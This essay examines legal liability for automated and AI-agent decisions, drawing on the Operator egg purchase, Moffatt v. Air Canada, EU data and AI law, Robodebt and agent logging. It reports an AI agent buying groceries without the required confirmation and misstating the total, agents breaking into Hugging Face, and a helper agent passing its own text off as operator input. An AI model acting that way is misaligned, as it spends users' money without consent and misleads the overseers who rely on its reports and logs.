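In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his column, which the NZ Herald republished, he logged Operator in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the minimum order was $20, so it moved on to Instacart. A few minutes after walking away from his computer, Fowler learned from his card app that he had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus a tip and four fees. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* puts the total at $31.43, while Operator reported $19.68.

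Fowler had asked for a search, so he didn't cause the purchase in any ordinary sense, although he made it possible by giving Operator access to his saved cards. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and it admitted that this safeguard had failed. It also said that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests this wasn't the only failure. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes another safeguard, which returns control to the user when the agent gets stuck, but it couldn't help here because Operator completed the purchase without trouble.

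OpenAI developed both the agent and the model inside it. If a smaller company had built the agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI could have blamed the company for not enforcing the confirmation in code, and the company could have blamed OpenAI for a model that ignored a clear instruction to ask.

The order came from Fowler's own Instacart account and was paid for with his saved card, so Instacart had no obvious reason to doubt it. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout page may have obscured some of the fees, which would explain why Operator reported the wrong total but not why it placed the order. His card issuer probably had even less reason for suspicion, since groceries are an ordinary purchase.

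American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so even a successful claim could leave Fowler paying the full $31.43. Card networks generally waive the $50, but he would still have to show that the purchase was unauthorised. The Truth in Lending Act defines unauthorised use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Fowler had given Operator access himself, and if he kept the eggs, he arguably benefited. It is also unclear how a definition that refers to a "person" applies to software.

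Instacart could have corrected the mistake by cancelling the order before delivery, the card issuer by reversing the charge, and OpenAI by reimbursing Fowler. Only OpenAI could stop Operator from doing the same to other people. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT's agent asks permission before a purchase, according to AARP, but it had made the same promise about Operator.

### Contracts made by software

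Instacart could argue that Fowler's agent had made a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing.

That rule prevents a company from getting out of a sale merely because its computer accepted the order, but it doesn't settle whose order it was. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract that an electronic agent helped make remains valid as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Fowler and Instacart would dispute whether Operator's purchase meets that condition.

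The Uniform Act also lets people cancel some mistaken transactions. If a shopper types 11 instead of 1 and the shop's software gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel, provided she reports the mistake promptly and returns the goods unused. But this rule covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with somebody else's program, so it doesn't cover Fowler's order, which his own agent placed.

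The law covers human assistants more fully. If Fowler had given an assistant his card and she had bought eggs against his instructions, the shop could often have held him to the sale because she appeared to have his permission. He could then have asked her to repay him. Operator has no money and owes no duties, so Fowler would have to claim against OpenAI, whose terms of service govern much of what he could recover.

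### Air Canada's chatbot

A company has more trouble avoiding responsibility for its own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered the case of Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that they could buy a ticket immediately and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied for the reduced fare within a week and spent months asking for the money.

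Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, but the fares and taxes listed in the decision give $670.88. The tribunal made two addition errors of $10 each, both at Moffatt's expense. Hardly anyone would go back to a tribunal over $20, and many automated errors go uncorrected for the same reason.

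Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development, because earlier cases concerned automated tools that followed a fixed program. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal that decided the case isn't a court. The decision also rests on negligence, which Air Canada made easy to find by supplying no information about how its chatbot worked. An airline with records of careful testing might have won.

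People still argue that an AI system is responsible for itself. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) describes the law as unclear on whether OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, are entities in their own right or an extension of OpenAI. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in its civil courts by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

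### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. Refusing someone a loan is significant enough to qualify, but buying $31 worth of eggs almost certainly isn't.

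Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision as a formality. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Cigna's reported 1.2-second reviews would be hard to defend by that standard. The GDPR doesn't protect Cigna's American patients, but since 2025 California has required a qualified health professional, rather than an AI tool, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

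The EU's Court of Justice dealt with divided responsibility in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. If that were right, she could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

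The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores from a language model to banks or landlords, depending on how they use the scores. If a landlord treats a score as one factor among several, the seller probably hasn't made the decision.

In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025, the court considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

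That is a demanding standard for a language model. A scoring company can recalculate a score with a higher income and report the difference. The user of a language model can also change the income and run the case again, but the answer may change for other reasons, such as the wording of the application. The user would need repeated runs to isolate the effect of income, and the model's written explanation wouldn't replace them.

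In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could then automate loan decisions more easily, although applicants could still ask for human intervention.

The EU AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, and decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits. The system must record events automatically, and the organisation using it must keep the logs for at least six months. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to override the system, and the system's design must help them guard against automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products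 such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

Much of the automation in this field falls outside those duties. The Act's credit scoring category explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank whose fraud detection system blocks a wedding ring purchase wouldn't face the duties under that category. The list of high-risk uses also doesn't include ordinary shopping.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

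However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, and it excludes property and data used for business. A manufacturer could be liable if its agent deleted someone's family photographs, but not if the agent bought overpriced eggs, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

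### Signed payment mandates

If the law depends on what the user authorised, better evidence of that would settle some disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, provides such evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the record.

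When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the user signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. When the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance that states what the agent may buy and under what conditions. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Suppose Fowler had signed an intent mandate for a dozen eggs at no more than $10 including delivery, valid until midnight. Software that checked purchases against the mandate would have rejected the $31.43 basket, however Operator had interpreted his request. If he had signed nothing, Instacart could not have produced a mandate to show that he had agreed. But Operator used Instacart's ordinary checkout, and a mandate protects the user only if the shop or the payment company requires one.

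A signature also doesn't prove that a purchase was what the user wanted. If Fowler had set a limit of $35 to be safe, the $31.43 purchase would have complied with his mandate, even though he wanted the cheapest eggs and they were cheaper elsewhere. Software can easily check a price limit, but to check that the eggs were the cheapest, it would need to know the prices in every other shop. He might also have signed a mandate that the agent had worded badly, just as people approve prompts they haven't properly read.

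Even with a mandate, who pays still depends on card network rules, contracts and consumer law. A mandate could even weaken the user's position, because a shop can answer a complaint by producing the mandate the user signed. A fair rule would have to distinguish a purchase that broke the mandate from one that followed it but was foolish. The user has a strong claim in the first case, but in the second a court may find no breach by the agent's provider.

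### Robodebt

Fowler could get OpenAI's attention by writing about his eggs in the Washington Post, but most people don't have that option. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no language model, shows what can happen to them. From 2015 to 2019, government software compared the income welfare recipients had declared with their employers' reports to the tax office. When the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt.

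Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income. Australia's financial year starts in July, so both periods fall in the same one. If her employer lists the whole year as her period of employment, the software spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and records A$500 of income in each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She is told to repay A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty, even though she was entitled to the money.

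Officials had used averaging before, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence, according to the royal commission's finding quoted in the law journal LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. They had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year. The new scheme was to cover 866,857, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. A pilot had suggested that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

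The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. That is a lot of money to someone living on benefits, but a lawyer could easily cost more. The government also wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from officials to recipients. Officials had previously used their legal powers to get information from employers before deciding that somebody owed money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although nobody had told them to keep the records. If they didn't reply, the software issued a debt based on their averaged income. A worker at the agency told a journalist that staff weren't allowed to check the results against evidence people had already provided.

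Individual complaints did little to stop the scheme. Managers judged it by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and a wrongful debt that somebody paid counted as a saving. The commission listed the administrative appeals tribunal among the institutions that failed to hinder the scheme. It later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with important legal conclusions, and that the agency bring such cases to senior officials' attention. Without these steps, the software can keep making the same mistake about other people after one person wins an appeal.

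Dishonesty also kept the scheme going. The commission found that two departments had deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigated Robodebt in 2017, and that one had concealed legal advice. Better appeals wouldn't have fixed that. Errors can also last without deceit. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) describes a comparable method in which officials used payslips to attribute income to days outside the period the law allowed. In that case, the ombudsman concluded that the department had misunderstood the law but genuinely believed its interpretation.

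APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. A year later it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts 54% of the individual payments below A$300 and a quarter below A$50. A further settlement in 2025 added A$475 million and brought the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion.

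Taxpayers therefore paid, and the people who ran the scheme mostly went unpunished. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, reports that Australia's anti-corruption commission named two former officials as corrupt in March 2026 but that nobody will be prosecuted.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain in plain language how they use automation, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. These recommendations cover simple software as well as AI. The EU AI Act, by contrast, probably wouldn't have applied to Robodebt, whose central rule was a division sum, because the Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by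 people.

### What a log has to hold

Without a record of how a decision came about, a victim may be unable to prove a mistake and an honest company may be unable to find it. A conversation transcript isn't enough. Fowler's would have shown that he asked for a search and that Operator reported spending $19.68, which was wrong. To reconstruct the purchase properly, an investigator would need several other records:

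| Record | What it would settle about the eggs |
|---|---|
| Every message from the user | Whether anything Fowler wrote could count as permission to buy |
| The model version and its instructions | Whether OpenAI had told it to confirm purchases |
| Permissions and saved notes | Why it could use the card, and whether an old preference influenced it |
| The pages the agent saw | Whether the checkout displayed all the fees |
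| Each safety check and its result | Whether the software asked for confirmation, or never ran the check |
| Each action and the reply to it | What Instacart charged, and when |

The log has to store the model's outputs as well as its inputs, because running the same request again may give a different answer. It should also record checks that passed. If a log contains only failures, an investigator can't tell whether a check on the purchase passed or never ran.

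*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a continuous agent built around such a log. The software records every model call, tool call, safety check and handover to another agent, and links each one to the message or timer that started it. It adds records without changing or deleting old ones, and rebuilds the agent's current memory by replaying all the records in order. The café owner could use a log like this to trace the false note about the dairy to the run that wrote it.

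Brady ran one copy of the system for 23 days, and it was in use on 19 of them. It produced 24,035 log entries, and its records took up 41.3 megabytes in total. At that rate, a year's records would take up less than a gigabyte, so the cost of storage is a poor reason not to keep them.

For example, Brady reconstructs 56 seconds of an agent's work on 28 March 2026. The log shows that the request passed the safety checks, the software classified it as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6, and six model calls and five tool calls followed. Brady says the agent diagnosed a fault in its own records during this work, but elsewhere in the paper dates that diagnosis to 15 March. A reader can't tell from the summary alone which date is right, but could presumably find out from the log.

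A more serious problem came to light on 21 March. The agent passes some work to helper agents, and a helper with a question for the operator could put text into the main agent's input as though the operator had typed it. The records showed these messages as normal user input, so a complete log could still be wrong about who did what. In a dispute like Fowler's, such a log could attribute an instruction to a customer who never gave it. Brady confirmed the fault and replaced the tool.

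One installation with one operator, described by the person who built it, can show that detailed logging is feasible, but not how well the method works in a large company or against somebody who wants to hide a mistake. Brady also chose the episodes as illustrations and didn't systematically check the agent's diagnoses. In a dispute, the company that made the mistake would usually hold the log, so the other side would want a copy kept by somebody independent, or at least signatures that reveal later changes.

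Logs create privacy problems too. A mailbox agent's log contains other people's messages, and the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would cover most card disputes, but it would not have helped a Robodebt recipient who was asked about wages from five years earlier.

### Should the deployer always pay?

Under negligence, the rule in Moffatt, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The proposal here is to hold the deployer strictly liable instead, so that it pays for a wrong decision however careful it was. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an airline with a chatbot or a bank with a fraud detector.

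Under the viability formula, whether a company profits from automating a decision depends partly on who pays for the errors. Suppose a company gains 8 cents from each automated decision and spends 2 cents on inference and review. One decision in a hundred is wrong and costs a customer $10, so errors cost customers an average of 10 cents per decision. If the company pays none of that, it makes 6 cents per decision while causing more harm than the decisions are worth. If it has to pay for the errors, it loses 4 cents per decision and must either improve the system or stop using it.

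Under a negligence rule, the company may keep its profit, because a court could find that an error rate of 1% is reasonable. To prove otherwise, a customer would have to investigate the company's testing, which nobody will do over $10. Strict liability spares her that work and puts the cost on the company, which chose the system, set its threshold and holds the logs. Similarly, employers are already generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if they hired and supervised them carefully.

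Deployers can object that they often don't control the part that failed. A café owner who rents an agent can't inspect the model or prevent its developer from changing it. If a shared fault hits a thousand cafés on one morning, strict liability could bankrupt many of them for somebody else's mistake. They could buy insurance, but insurers dislike losses that hit all their policyholders at once. This is a good reason to let deployers recover their costs from the developer, but a weaker reason to make the customer work out which of them was at fault, as the SCHUFA case shows.

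Strict liability for software alone could also lead companies to keep people who make worse decisions. Suppose human clerks get 3% of the same cases wrong and each error again does $10 of harm, but customers can prove negligence in only a fifth of those errors. The clerks' mistakes cost the company 6 cents per decision and the software's cost it 10 cents, although the clerks do three times as much harm. If the two cost the same to run, the company will keep the clerks. The law could avoid this by holding companies strictly liable for certain kinds of decision, whether people or software make them.

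Strict liability is also hard to apply when nobody can say what the right decision was. An airline that promises a refund it doesn't offer has clearly made an error, and so has a government that demands money nobody owes. But a bank that refuses a loan to someone who might have repaid it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Making the bank pay for every such refusal would mean guessing whether each applicant would have repaid. For decisions like these, a right to an explanation and a proper review makes more sense than automatic compensation.

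Small losses are the hardest problem for the proposal, because liability affects a company only if people claim. If one in twenty of the customers who lose $10 asks for it back, the company in the example pays half a cent per decision and still makes 5.5 cents. Cigna expected about that share of patients to appeal. Strict liability would therefore need to be supplemented by regulators and class actions, or by a duty to repay everyone affected once the company discovers a fault. Such a duty would suit automated systems, because a company with good logs can search for every case the fault affected.

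Fowler's egg purchase doesn't fit the proposal neatly, because he was the one using Operator. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, and a liability rule should exclude them too. The agent's provider would then have to pay for purchases outside the user's instructions, much as card issuers cover most of the losses from a stolen card. OpenAI could afford the $31.43 charge, and having to pay for every such purchase would give it a good reason to enforce the confirmation in code.
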